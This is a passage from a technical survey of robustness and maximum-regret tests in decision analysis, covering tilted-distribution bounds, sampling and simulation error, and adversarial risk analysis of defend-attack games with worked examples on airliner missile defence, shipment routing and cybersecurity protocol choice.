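The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. Watson and Holmes show that the worst distribution in this neighborhood "tilts" p₀ toward the states with the largest losses. They apply the result to the difference in loss between two actions, which here is the rival's advantage D:

p_λ(s) = p₀(s) × e^(λD(s)) / Z, where Z is the average of e^(λD(s)) under p₀

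The number λ measures how strong the tilt is. A bound on the regret follows in two steps. Writing out the divergence of any p from the tilted distribution gives

KL(p, p_λ) = KL(p, p₀) − λ × (average of D under p) + ln Z

A divergence is never negative, and KL(p, p₀) is at most C, so for every λ above zero

average of D under p ≤ (C + ln Z) / λ

The two sides are equal when p is the tilted distribution whose divergence from p₀ is C. The pairwise maximum regret is therefore the smallest value of the right-hand side over all λ.

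For the site owner with L = 100, a nominal p of 0.12 and C = 0.029, the bound reaches its minimum of 5 at λ = 0.0095, where ln Z is about 0.0187. The tilted distribution at this λ has p = 0.05. The neighborhood extends up to about p = 0.205, so it closely matches the owner's interval of 0.05 to 0.20.

The same radius, C = 0.029, has a very different effect on a rare event. At the second site, where the nominal probability is 0.001, the neighborhood contains every p from 0 to about 0.016, and the maximum regret of protecting is the full price of 10. Watson and Holmes regard the choice of radius as an open problem.

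They also use the formula when the analyst has only a sample of states from a simulation. Each sampled state gets a weight of e^(λD), and the weighted average of D estimates the worst case. As λ grows, a few states with large losses dominate the average, and the estimate becomes unreliable. They suggest going no further than the radius at which 1% of the sample has 99% of the weight.

The worst case is easy to picture when the neighborhood is based on a distance between distributions. The total variation neighborhood, for example, contains every distribution the analyst can reach by moving up to a share r of the probability from some states to others. The worst move shifts probability from the states where the rival does worst relative to the chosen action to the state where the rival does best. In the example from Nakharutai and colleagues, with nominal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1,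 the worst moves for a₁ are as follows.

| Rival | Nominal advantage over a₁ | Most damaging move | r at which the rival draws level | Advantage at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | −0.9 | From state 1 to state 2 | 0.11 | −0.1 |
| a₃ | −0.5 | From state 2 to state 3 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| a₄ | −0.1 | From state 1 to state 3 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| a₅ | −2.8 | From state 1 to state 3 | 0.28 | −1.8 |

a₄ is the first alternative to overtake a₁, but a₃ gives the largest regret at r = 0.1. Ruggeri and colleagues developed tools for finding the most sensitive direction when both probabilities and utilities vary.

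*Joint Sensitivity in Bayesian Decision Theory* (Ruggeri, 2003) warned that joint changes in the prior and the utilities can be very influential, and the owner's case is an example. At the nominal inputs, protecting is ahead of going without by 2. If every utility may be off by 1, the worst errors lower protecting's average by 1 and raise the average for going without by 1, so the two options tie and the maximum regret is 0. If p may be off by 0.05, the maximum regret is 3, as found earlier. If both may be off, it is 5, because the lead of 2 is subtracted only once from the combined effect of the errors.

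### Sampling input pairs

Many real problems have no linear structure, for example when expected utilities come from a simulation program or the class consists of curves with uncertain coefficients. The analyst can then draw R input pairs at random, find the best action for each and record the regret of the chosen decision. *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) mentions a similar approach for sets of probabilities, sampling members of the set and solving an ordinary decision problem for each.

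If each recorded regret is exact, the largest one cannot exceed the true maximum, because every sampled pair is in the classes. It may be lower, but the analyst can limit how much of the sampling distribution lies above it. Consider the pairs with the highest regrets that together make up a share δ of the sampling distribution. The sampled maximum can leave more than this share above it only if all R draws missed these pairs. If the draws are independent, the chance of this is at most (1 − δ)^R. To keep the chance at or below β, the analyst needs

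R ≥ ln β / ln(1 − δ)

With β and δ both at 5%, R must be at least 58.4, so 59 draws are enough. The formula doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs. The table gives results for the site owner, with p and L drawn uniformly from their intervals. The last column is the median result, so half of all samples of that size would give a lower figure.

| Draws | Share that may lie above the sampled maximum, with 95% confidence | Median sampled maximum regret of protecting |
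|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 3% | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.9 |

Checking the four corners gives the exact maximum, 6. An owner who tolerates a regret of up to 5.5 and uses 100 draws would usually pass a decision that should fail.

The guarantee limits the share of pairs whose regret exceeds the sampled maximum, but not how large those regrets are. Suppose one pair in 10,000 has a regret of 1,000 and all the others have a regret below 1. A sample of 100 pairs contains none of the high-regret pairs 99% of the time, and a sample of 10,000 contains none 37% of the time. The guarantee still holds, because the high-regret pairs are only 0.01% of all pairs.

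The shortfall tends to grow with the number of uncertain inputs, even without such isolated pairs. Suppose a rival's advantage is the sum of 20 separate items, each anywhere between 0 and 1. The maximum is 20, but 10,000 uniform draws will typically find nothing above about 15, because all 20 items are almost never near their upper limits at once. A linear program immediately finds the maximum by setting every item to 1.

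The share also depends on how the analyst samples. Drawing the logarithm of p uniformly gives more weight to low probabilities than drawing p uniformly, so "3% of the distribution" covers different pairs in each case. The analyst uses the sampling distribution only to search the classes. Unless it also represents the owner's beliefs, 3% is not the probability that the regret exceeds the sampled maximum.

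A sampled test can therefore show that a decision fails, but not that it passes. Sampling can stop at the first pair with a regret above the tolerance, since one such pair is enough for the decision to fail. If the sample contains no such pair, an unsampled one may still exceed the tolerance.

### Noisy estimates and the opposite error

When the analyst estimates expected utilities by simulation, the estimated regrets are inexact and tend to be too high, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. If ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 1, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 above the true value. Each action's estimated regret is then also about 1.54 on average, although its true regret is zero.

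Taking the maximum over many input pairs makes this worse. At p = 0.10 and L = 100, the owner's two actions are equally good. If the analyst estimates the cost of going without protection from 1,000 simulated years, the standard error is 0.95, and the estimated regret of protecting averages 0.38 even though the true regret is zero. If the analyst tests 1,000 pairs, all about this close to a tie, the largest estimated regret will be around 3. An owner with a tolerance of 2 would then reject a decision that has almost no regret anywhere in the class.

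The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Drawing more input pairs reduces the first error but gives the second more chances to occur. Simulating more years per pair reduces the second error slowly, since cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many years.

**Common random numbers** reduce the noise with little extra work. The analyst uses the same simulated years for every action, so that chance affects all of them alike. In the example where a storm also closes the road at a cost of 1,000, simulating 1,000 years separately for each action at p = 0.12 gives the estimated difference between the two actions a standard error of about 15. If both actions face the same simulated storms, the road closures cancel and the standard error is about 1. Separate simulations would need about 220 times as many years to reach the same precision.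 The weighting method of Watson and Holmes also reuses random draws, evaluating every distribution in the neighborhood with a single sample of states.

**Fresh samples** remove the bias that comes from picking the highest estimate. The analyst uses one set of simulations to find the worst input pair and the best rival there, then estimates that rival's advantage again from new simulations. For the pair that seemed to have a regret of 3, the new estimate would be close to zero, with a standard error of 0.95. On average, the new estimate equals the rival's true advantage at that pair, which can't exceed the true maximum regret. It therefore tends to underestimate the maximum regret if the first stage picked the wrong pair or rival. Augmented probability simulation, described in a later section, avoids estimating every action's expected utility separately.

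Searching for the worst pair of probabilities and utilities is usually better than drawing pairs at random. If the problem is linear or bilinear and small, the analyst can check every corner. If it is larger, the analyst can fix the utilities and solve a linear program for the worst probabilities, then fix those probabilities and solve another for the worst utilities, and repeat. No step lowers the regret. For the decision to protect, a search starting from p = 0.20 and L = 150 first moves p to 0.05, which raises the regret to 2.5, and then moves L to 80, which raises it to 6.

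A search of this kind can also stop too early. Suppose outcome X has a utility x between 40 and 70, outcome Y has a utility of 50, and the probability of rain, p, is between 0.45 and 0.60. The chosen action gives Y if it rains and X if it doesn't, and the rival does the reverse, so the rival's advantage is (2p − 1) × (x − 50). At p = 0.45 and x = 40 the advantage is 1, and changing either input alone makes it smaller, so a search that reaches this point stops there. The maximum is 4, at p = 0.60 and x = 70.

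Starting the search from many pairs, such as the worst few in a random sample, makes this less likely. The search still gives only a lower bound on the maximum regret, but a relaxed linear program gives an upper bound. If the tolerance lies between the two bounds, the analyst can split the classes into smaller pieces and compute both bounds for each piece, where the relaxation is usually tighter. Any piece whose upper bound is within the tolerance needs no further work.

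## Defensive decisions against an adversary, 2006 to 2016

The probability of an attack, unlike that of a storm, depends on whether the owner protects the site, because an intruder may notice the protection and go elsewhere. It also depends on what the intruder wants and believes, which intruders have good reason to hide.

The analyst advises the Defender, whose opponent is the Attacker. The Defender usually knows their own utilities fairly well and can estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. The Attacker's utilities and probabilities are the contentious inputs. The analyst can therefore test a defence by varying the Attacker's inputs while keeping the Defender's utility function fixed. Every regret is then in the Defender's units, so the analyst does not have to scale several utility functions against one another.

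### Protecting airliners from missiles

In the mid-2000s the US Congress was considering whether to fit commercial aircraft with devices that deflect shoulder-fired heat-seeking missiles. In *Should We Protect Commercial Airplanes Against Surface-to-Air Missile Attacks by Terrorists?*, von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan (2006) analyzed this choice with a decision tree for a single attempted attack within ten years. Their base case assumed a 50% chance of an attempt, a $100 billion loss to the economy from a fatal crash, and a $10 billion cost for the devices. Installing the devices had an expected cost of about $15 billion, against $19 billion for not installing them. When they cut the chance of an attempt to 25% and the economic loss to $50 billion, the expected cost was about $12 billion with the devices and $5 billion without them, so the recommendation reversed.

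The analysts met objections from the other side of the debate whichever result they presented, so they eventually stopped presenting a base case and showed only how the answer changed with the inputs. Of 17 inputs, only three mattered much. With every other input at its base value, installing the devices was better if the chance of an attempt was above 37%, if the economic loss was above $74.3 billion, or if the devices cost less than $13.8 billion.

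These are switching points, not regrets. With everything else at its base value, the tree reduces to a short formula, in billions of dollars:

advantage of installing = p × (0.293 × E + 0.216) − C − 1

Here p is the chance of an attempt, E the economic loss from a crash and C the cost of the devices. The final 1 is the cost of false alarms. If p lies between 0.25 and 0.5 and E between 50 and 100, with C at 10, the maximum regret is about 7 for installing and 4 for not installing. Over the full ranges that von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan considered for these three inputs, installing has the smaller maximum regret, about 51 compared with 141 for not installing.

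The formula also assumes that the devices would deter half of all attempts. If they deterred nobody, installing them would be worse by about $0.1 billion in the base case, which is nearly a tie. Terrorists might also switch to weapons that the devices cannot stop, or attack foreign airlines that lack them. Von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan considered these reactions by far the most important subject for further research. Their tree includes a number for deterrence but does not model how a terrorist would choose.

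### The Nash defence

Game theory supplies such an account. In the sequential defend-attack game, the Defender chooses a defence d, and the Attacker sees it and chooses an attack a, which may be no attack at all. The result s, such as success or failure, is uncertain. Each side has its own utilities and its own probabilities for the result, so each has its own expected utility for every combination of attack and defence:

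ψ_A(a, d) = sum over s of u_A(a, s) × p_A(s | a, d)

ψ_D(a, d) = sum over s of u_D(d, s) × p_D(s | a, d)

The Attacker's best response to d is the attack with the highest ψ_A(a, d), written a\*(d). The Defender anticipates this response to each defence and picks accordingly:

Nash defence = the d with the highest ψ_D(a\*(d), d)

To find the Nash defence, the Defender has to know u_A and p_A. Game theorists call this a common knowledge assumption. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua argue that it fails in counterterrorism, where the participants try to conceal information. In games with private information, each side instead has a probability distribution over the other's possible types. These games still assume that both sides start from the same distribution and know that they do, which Rios and Rios Insua also find unrealistic.

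Suppose the danger at the owner's site is now a break-in, which costs the owner 100 if the site is unprotected. Protection costs 10 and always prevents a break-in. An attempt costs the intruder 22 in effort and risk, and a successful one brings a gain of G. The owner's best guess is that G is 15. At that value, the intruder stays away whatever the owner does, so the Nash defence is to leave the site unprotected.

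If the owner knows only that G is between 0 and 25, the maximum regret of going without protection is 90, because an intruder with G above 22 will certainly attack an unprotected site and the owner will lose 100 instead of the 10 lost by protecting it. The maximum regret of protecting is 10, when G is below 22 and the protection is unnecessary.

In the earlier examples, regret grew gradually past the switching point. Here the regret of going without jumps from 0 to 90 as G passes 22, because G affects the owner only through the intruder's decision to attack or not. An error in the estimate of G is harmless if the estimate and the true value are on the same side of 22, but even a tiny error that crosses 22 can cause a large regret. Because of these jumps, checking only the corners of the class of Attackers may miss the worst one, since some combinations of responses may occur only in the interior.

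### Forecasting the attack

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) replaces the single guess about the Attacker with a probability distribution F over the Attacker's utilities and probabilities. Each Attacker drawn from F has a best response to each defence. The Defender's forecast for an attack is the share of Attackers who would choose it:

p_D(a | d) = probability, under F, that a is the Attacker's best response to d

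ARA defence = the d with the highest sum over a of ψ_D(a, d) × p_D(a | d)

The forecast is easy to compute by simulation. The analyst draws, say, 10,000 Attackers from F, finds each one's best response to d, and counts how many choose each attack. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) still derives its forecast this way. The Attacker maximizes expected utility, and the attack is random only because the Defender is uncertain about the Attacker's judgments.

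If the owner considers every G from 0 to 25 equally likely, the intruder attacks an unprotected site with probability 3/25, or 0.12. The expected loss without protection is 12, so the ARA defence is to protect. The Nash defence is not to protect, because the best guess of G, 15, is below 22.

Rios and Rios Insua contrast this with an earlier proposal by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, who also modeled the Attacker's problem but made the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility for the Attacker. Under that rule, an Attacker who slightly prefers staying away would still attack almost half the time. Rios and Rios Insua object that such an Attacker would always stay away if he maximized expected utility.

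ARA takes more work when the Attacker cannot see the defence. Rios and Rios Insua give the example of a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights that terrorists might try to hijack. For their Defender, marshals have an expected utility of 72 if there is an attempt and 80 if there isn't. Without marshals the figures are 28 and 100. Marshals are therefore better when the probability of an attempt is above 20/64, or about 0.31. To estimate that probability, the Defender has to consider how likely the terrorists think it is that marshals are aboard, which depends on how they imagine the Defender reasoning about them, and so on. When no information remains for the next step, the analyst ends the sequence with a noninformative distribution. Rios and Rios Insua want that distribution to pass a sensitivity test before anyone relies on the analysis.

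The Attacker may also choose in some way other than maximizing expected utility. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, separate uncertainty about how the Attacker chooses, which they call "concept uncertainty", from uncertainty about the Attacker's utilities, beliefs and resources. A maximum regret test over utilities and probabilities covers only the second kind, so a defence that passes it may still do badly against an opponent who follows a habit or picks targets at random.

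### Limited reasoning and the worst case

Level-k models allow for opponents who think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player ignores the other side, and a player at each higher level responds to an opponent one level below. In experiments, people rarely reason beyond level 2 or 3. DuBois, Peper and Albert (2023), in *Interdicting attack plans with boundedly-rational players and multiple attackers*, illustrate these models with a thief who can steal a server by two routes. Without controls, one route succeeds with probability 0.102 and the other with 0.09. An opportunistic thief takes the easier route, so a Defender who can afford one control blocks it. A thief who expects this takes the other route, and a Defender who foresees the switch blocks that one. If three quarters of the thieves are opportunistic and one quarter are more strategic, the Defender's best choice is a third control.

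Rothschild, McLay and Guikema (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis with Incomplete Information*, applied level-k reasoning to a defend-attack game in which the Attacker may learn only part of what the Defender has done. Their method needs probability distributions for the uncertain inputs. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* (McLay, Rothschild and Guikema, 2012), a companion paper, dropped that requirement. In it, they set upper and lower limits for inputs that the players can bound but cannot easily describe with probabilities, and calculated the outcome under the worst combination.

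This rule applies a worst-case criterion to level-k players, so it does not measure regret. When Ríos Insua and colleagues proposed a regret-based procedure in 2016, they knew of no other direct use of robust methods in adversarial risk analysis (ARA).

### The three-stage procedure

Their procedure for a sequential game starts with the simplest analysis and adds complexity only if a test fails.

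1. Find the Nash defence using the best estimates of the Attacker's utilities and probabilities. Then replace these estimates with classes, find the best defence for each pair of utilities and probabilities, and compute the maximum regret of the Nash defence. If it is small, use the Nash defence.
2. If it is large, put a probability distribution F on the Attacker's inputs and find the ARA defence. Then let F itself vary over a class of distributions and see how much the forecast, the ARA defence and its expected utility change. If they are stable, use the ARA defence. If not, collect more information and narrow the classes.
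3. If no more information is available and the ARA defence is still unstable, choose the defence with the smallest maximum regret over the class of distributions, and report that the decision is not stable.

Simulating more Attackers reduces the noise in the forecast for a given F but leaves the Defender as unsure as before about which F is right, so it does not replace the extra information in the second stage.

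An unstable Nash defence also casts doubt on the analysis behind it. If plausible changes in the Attacker's inputs lead to very different defences, the result depends mostly on the assumption that the Defender knows those inputs. Ríos Insua and colleagues take this as a reason to move to ARA. An analyst could also narrow the classes before introducing any distribution, which makes a large difference in their example.

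### Three routes for a shipment

Ríos Insua and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an organization, the Defender, that has to make a trip. It can take a safe route for 100,000, or a dangerous route that costs nothing unless someone attacks. On the dangerous route it can pay 50,000 for protection. A successful attack destroys some fraction of assets worth 200,000, which the Defender expects to be about 30% with protection and about 70% without it. The Attacker sees the Defender's choice and then decides whether to attack.

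The Defender is strongly risk averse, with a utility of −e^(3x) for a cost of x, where x is in units of 100,000. This gives the following expected utilities.

| Route | If the Attacker attacks | If the Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, protected | −29.67 | −4.48 |
| Dangerous, unprotected | −106.03 | −1 |
| Safe | not possible | −20.08 |

An attack costs the Attacker 10,000 and gains an amount proportional to the fraction of assets destroyed, up to 30,000 for total destruction. The Attacker expects to destroy about 31% of the assets on the protected route and 32% on the unprotected one, so the average gain is slightly below the cost. But the Attacker likes risk and therefore slightly prefers to attack. Staying away has a utility of 1, while attacking has a utility of 1.001 on the protected route and 1.002 on the unprotected one. The Defender therefore expects an attack on either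 dangerous route, and the Nash defence is the safe route.

The forecast depends on margins of one or two parts in a thousand. A slightly lower gain for the Attacker would change the unprotected route from the worst choice to the best.

To test the Nash defence, Ríos Insua and colleagues let the Attacker's gain from total destruction range from 10,000 to 50,000. They also varied the Attacker's beliefs about how much an attack would destroy. These beliefs are beta distributions, which cover values between 0 and 1 and have two parameters, c and e, with mean c/(c + e). For the protected route, c ranges from 0 to 3 and e from 1 to 6. For the unprotected route, c ranges from 2 to 8 and e from 10 to 14.

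They drew 1,000 Attackers at random from these intervals. The protected route was the best defence against 45.4% of them, the unprotected route against 23.6%, and the safe route against 31%. They judged the safe route's maximum regret of 19.08 too large, without giving a tolerance, and moved on to ARA.

For the ARA stage, they treated every value in the intervals as equally likely and drew 10,000 Attackers. Of these, 40.6% would attack a protected shipment and 76.4% an unprotected one. The expected utilities are then:

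- protected: 0.406 × (−29.67) + 0.594 × (−4.48) = −14.7
- unprotected: 0.764 × (−106.03) + 0.236 × (−1) = −81.2
- safe: −20.08

The ARA defence is the protected route. To test it, they replaced each uniform distribution with a beta distribution over the same interval and let both parameters vary between 0.5 and 1.5. They drew 100 sets of parameters and repeated the whole analysis for each, and the protected route was the best defence every time. They reported regrets of 0 for the protected route, 37.91 for the unprotected route and 8.54 for the safe route.

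### Regret against each possible Attacker

Ríos Insua and colleagues gave a maximum regret against individual Attackers only for the safe route, but their expected utilities are enough to calculate it for all three routes. An Attacker affects the Defender only by attacking or not attacking each of the two dangerous routes, so there are four cases to check.

| What the Attacker would do | Share of Attackers | Best defence | Regret, protected | Regret, unprotected | Regret, safe |
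|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack either dangerous route | 31% | Safe | 9.59 | 85.95 | 0 |
| Attack only a protected shipment | 10% | Unprotected | 28.67 | 0 | 19.08 |
| Attack only an unprotected shipment | 45% | Protected | 0 | 101.55 | 15.60 |
| Attack neither | 14% | Unprotected | 3.48 | 0 | 19.08 |
| **Maximum regret** | | | **28.67** | **101.55** | **19.08** |

Ríos Insua and colleagues rejected the safe route because its maximum regret was too large, but it has the smallest maximum regret of the three routes. The protected route, which they adopted instead, would have failed the same test by a wider margin. Guarding against the worst Attacker, an approach similar to that of McLay and colleagues, also leads to the safe route, because its worst-case value of −20.08 is better than the other routes' −29.67 and −106.03.

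The shares are approximate because they combine the published results of two simulations. The 31% and 45% come directly from the first. The other two were calculated from the 40.6% of Attackers who would attack a protected shipment, a group made up of the 31% who attack either route and the roughly 10% who attack only the protected one.

All four cases are possible within the stated intervals. If total destruction would bring the Attacker only 10,000, an attack can at best recover its cost, so this Attacker spares both routes. At a gain of 50,000, the response depends on the Attacker's beliefs:

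| Route | Parameters (c, e) | Fraction the Attacker expects to destroy | Attacker's expected utility from attacking | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | (3, 1) | 75% | 4.38 | Attack |
| Protected | (0.5, 6) | 8% | 0.76 | Spare |
| Unprotected | (8, 10) | 44% | 1.92 | Attack |
| Unprotected | (2, 14) | 12.5% | 0.85 | Spare |

Beliefs about the two routes can vary separately within the intervals, so any response to the protected route can go with any response to the unprotected one.

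Measured in money, the three maximum regrets are much closer together. The Defender considers a protected shipment under attack as bad as a sure cost of about 113,000, and an unprotected one under attack as bad as about 155,000. The maximum regrets are about 113,000 for the protected route, 105,000 for the unprotected route and 100,000 for the safe route. The safe route still has the smallest, but the unprotected route now has a smaller one than the protected route. The Defender's utility function is so steep that raising the cost from 50,000 to 155,000 loses more than five times as much utility as raising it from nothing to 100,000.

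The protected route's maximum regret of 28.67 comes entirely from the second case, in which the Attacker would attack a protected shipment but leave an unprotected one alone. This happens when the Attacker believes that an attack would destroy more of a protected shipment than of an unprotected one. Ríos Insua and colleagues allow for this possibility, but a Defender might well consider it absurd. If the Defender rules it out, the protected route's maximum regret falls to 9.59, while the safe route's stays at 19.08. The protected route then has the smallest maximum regret, and the Defender reaches the ARA recommendation without assigning a probability to any Attacker.

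### Why the later test gives a different verdict

The protected route has a maximum regret of 28.67 against individual Attackers, but it had zero regret in all 100 samples. The two tests compare it with different alternatives and vary different things.

When the analyst tests a defence against individual Attackers, its rival is the best defence for that particular Attacker. When the analyst tests it against a distribution of Attackers, its rival is the one defence that is best on average for the whole distribution. No single defence can do better on average than choosing the best one for each Attacker. For any distribution F, therefore:

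regret under F ≤ average regret against the Attackers in F ≤ maximum regret against individual Attackers

The routing example gives these figures when every value in the intervals is equally likely.

| Route | Regret under F | Average regret against individual Attackers | Maximum regret against individual Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 0 | 6.2 | 28.67 |
| Unprotected | 66.5 | 72.7 | 101.55 |
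| Safe | 5.4 | 11.6 | 19.08 |

In every row, the average regret is 6.2 higher than the regret under F. The difference is the value of perfect information about the Attacker, which the test over distributions leaves out.

The second reason the verdicts differ is that the class of distributions allows a much narrower range of attack probabilities. The probability q that a protected shipment is attacked is 0 or 1 for an individual Attacker, who either attacks or doesn't, but somewhere in between for a distribution of Attackers. The protected route's expected utility is −4.48 − 25.19q, which beats the safe route when q is below 0.62. With every value equally likely, q is 0.406, and the beta distributions in the class mostly keep it near that figure. If the class included distributions concentrated on a single Attacker, the protected route's maximum regret would be 28.67 again.

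Banks and colleagues write that ARA solutions tend to be more robust than Nash solutions because they account for uncertainty about the Attacker, and they cite examples from Ekin and colleagues, some of which involve cybersecurity. In the routing example, at least, comparing the safe route's regret of 19.08 with the protected route's 0 is no evidence for this, because the safe route's figure comes from a harder test. When both routes are tested on the same 100 sampled distributions, the safe route's regret is at most 8.54 and the protected route's is 0. The protected route still does better there, but by less than the published difference of 19.08.

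The zero is also too optimistic, because a random sample can miss the worst members of a class. Suppose the distributions lean as far as the class allows toward large gains for the Attacker and heavy expected losses on the protected route. A rough calculation then puts the probability of an attack on a protected shipment at about 0.9, well above 0.62, and the safe route is better by about 7. At the opposite extreme, the probability is about 0.03 and the safe route's regret is about 15. The ARA defence can therefore do worse than the safe route within the class, but its maximum regret is smaller.

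The regret of 37.91 for the unprotected route cannot be its maximum over the class either. The class includes the uniform distributions that Ríos Insua and colleagues started from, and under those the unprotected route is 66.5 worse than the protected one. The three routes rank the same with either figure.

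## Simulation tests of cybersecurity defences, 2019 to 2025

In the shipment example, the Defender had three routes and the Attacker only had to decide whether to attack, so testing a decision against 1,000 Attackers was easy. A cybersecurity problem can have dozens of defences and dozens of attacks, and the analyst may have to estimate every expected utility by simulation. In *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, El-Amine (2021) knew of no algorithm that worked across a broad range of ARA models, and noted that the number of possible decisions grows exponentially with the number of strategic objectives. Ekin and colleagues proposed a faster way to solve such games and a stability test that uses it.

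The standard approach, Monte Carlo simulation, estimates each expected utility by averaging simulated outcomes. For each defence, the analyst simulates every attack Q times to find the Attacker's best response, then simulates that response P times to estimate the Defender's expected utility:

simulated outcomes = number of defences × (number of attacks × Q + P)

With 40 defences, 31 attacks and 1,000 simulations for each estimate, solving the game for one Attacker takes 1.28 million simulated outcomes. Testing the solution against 10,000 possible Attackers means solving the game 10,000 more times, which takes 12.8 billion. The analyst can reuse the Defender's expected utilities, because the Defender's inputs don't change during the test. But nearly all the computation is on the Attacker's side, and it has to be repeated whenever the Attacker's beliefs change.

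### Finding the best action by sampling

Bielza, Müller and Ríos Insua (1999), in *Decision Analysis by Augmented Probability Simulation*, introduced a method that estimates expected utilities and looks for the best action at the same time. The analyst treats the action as if it were random, and builds a joint distribution over actions and states:

π(d, s) is proportional to u(d, s) × p(s | d)

Summing over the states s gives each action a total probability proportional to its expected utility, so the most probable action (the mode) has the highest expected utility. Every utility must be positive, which the analyst can ensure by adding the same constant to all of them.

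In the site owner's original problem, where p = 0.12 and L = 100, adding 110 to every utility makes them all positive.

| Action | State | Probability of the state | Utility + 110 | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Event | 0.12 | 100 | 12 | 6.1% |
| Protect | No event | 0.88 | 100 | 88 | 44.4% |
| Go without | Event | 0.12 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| Go without | No event | 0.88 | 110 | 96.8 | 48.9% |

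Protecting has 50.5% of the total and going without has 49.5%, so protecting is best. In a large problem the analyst can't list every combination, but can draw from the distribution with a Markov chain, a random walk whose long-run frequencies match it. Ekin and colleagues mainly use a version called Metropolis-Hastings:

1. Start from some action and state, and propose a different action at random.
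2. Draw a state using the probabilities that apply under the proposed action.
3. Divide the utility of the new pair by the utility of the old one. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the new pair. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. Record the current action and repeat. After discarding the early steps, take the most frequent action as the best.

Suppose the chain is at "protect" and the proposal is to go without protection. In 88% of draws there is no event, the utility rises from 100 to 110, and the chain moves. In the other 12% the utility falls to 10, and the chain moves only one time in ten. The chain spends most of its time on good actions, so it uses few simulations on bad ones.

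The example also shows the method's weakness, since it takes about 40,000 independent draws to tell 50.5% from 49.5% with reasonable confidence. The analyst can widen this gap by raising the expected utilities to a power H, which is done by drawing H states at each step and multiplying their utility ratios. At H = 100, protecting has 88% of the total. A larger added constant narrows the gap. If the owner had added 1,010 instead of 110, protecting would have only 50.05% at H = 1, and the analyst would need a much higher power to separate the two actions.

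Ekin and colleagues solve a game by putting one chain inside another. The outer chain moves among the Defender's options. Each time it proposes a defence it has not tried before, an inner chain finds the Attacker's best response. The formula for the number of draws includes the lengths of the two chains but not the number of defences or attacks.

### How much time it saves

Ekin and colleagues compared the two methods on a small game in which each side chooses what proportion of its resources to commit, from 0 to 1. They increased the number of simulations until 90% of repeated runs found the best decision, and then timed each method on the same server.

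| Spacing between options | Options per side | Monte Carlo | Augmented probability simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.007 seconds | 0.240 seconds |
| 0.01 | 101 | 13.479 seconds | 2.461 seconds |

Monte Carlo is 34 times faster than the chains on the coarse grid but more than five times slower on the fine one. With options 0.001 apart, it gave no stable answer even with 10 million simulations per defence. A test against 10,000 Attackers on the fine grid would take about 37 hours with Monte Carlo and 7 hours with the chains. The chains are faster there even though they use very high powers, with each of the outer chain's 300 steps drawing 6,000 states.

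Naveiro, Ekin and colleagues (2022) suggested in a later talk, *Augmented Probability Simulation for solving Sequential Games*, using Monte Carlo for a broad first search and then the chains to search the promising region more finely.

Much of the effort in both methods goes into separating decisions that are almost equally good, which a maximum regret test doesn't require. If the search returns a defence whose expected utility is 0.01 below the best, the calculated regret is 0.01 too low, which hardly matters when the tolerance is 0.5. However, the test does require expected utilities, and the chains only give the most frequent decision. After each search, the analyst therefore also has to simulate the expected utilities of the chosen defence and the defence that the search found.

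### The threshold test

Ekin and colleagues' test starts with the Nash defence, a class of utilities and a class of probabilities for the Attacker, a number of draws R, and a threshold, which is their term for the tolerance.

1. Draw a utility function u and probabilities p for the Attacker at random from the classes.
2. Solve the game again for this Attacker to find the best defence.
3. Compute the regret of the original defence.
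4. If the regret is above the threshold, stop and declare the defence unstable. Otherwise draw another Attacker.
5. If all R draws stay within the threshold, declare the defence stable.

Because the test stops early, it doesn't give the maximum regret of a decision that fails. A decision may also pass only because the random draws missed the worst Attackers.

The formula printed for step 3 in the 2020 text differs from the standard definition of regret. Write a′(d) for the sampled Attacker's best response to defence d, and d′ for the best defence against that Attacker. The standard regret of the chosen defence d is

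ψ_D(a′(d′), d′) − ψ_D(a′(d), d)

Ekin and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order from the standard definition, and their symbol for the Attacker's response doesn't show which Attacker is responding. If it is the sampled Attacker, the formula gives the regret with a minus sign, which is never above zero, so every defence would pass. If it is the Attacker assumed in the original analysis, the formula instead gives the amount that switching to d′ would lose if the original inputs were correct. Naveiro Flores's doctoral thesis, *Contribuciones a la Seguridad del Aprendizaje Automático* (2020), which has a chapter on this method, prints the same formula. The error seems to be only in the notation, because the result Ekin and colleagues published for their main example agrees with the standard definition.

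### Ten security protocols

In that example, an organization worth €7 million (the Defender) chooses among ten levels of protection against a hacker. Level 0 costs €50,000 and each further level adds €50,000. Level 9 is safe but cumbersome. If an attack succeeds, the organization loses its whole value. The Defender is risk averse, with a utility of −e^(0.4x) for a cost of x million euros.

The Attacker sees the defence level and decides whether to attack. A successful attack brings a net gain of €1.97 million, and a failed one loses €0.53 million. The Attacker's utility for a gain of y million euros is e^(r×y), where r measures the Attacker's appetite for risk. The original analysis assumes r = 1 and gives both sides the same probabilities of success. The Attacker then attacks levels 0 to 7 and leaves levels 8 and 9 alone. Level 8 costs less than level 9, so it is the Nash defence.

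Ekin and colleagues tested defence level 8 against 10,000 simulated Attackers. They drew r uniformly between 0 and 2 and varied the Attacker's beliefs slightly around the original probabilities. Level 9 was the best defence against 42% of the Attackers, level 8 against 25% and level 7 against 16%. They reported a maximum regret of 42.5% of the total optimal expected utility. They concluded that level 8 was too sensitive to the Attacker's inputs, but did not state a threshold.

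### The same example by hand

The published tables are enough to check these results without simulation. The following calculations are a reworking of the example, and keep the Attacker's beliefs at their original values. An Attacker who thinks an attack will succeed with probability q attacks when

q × exp(1.97r) + (1 − q) × exp(−0.53r) > 1

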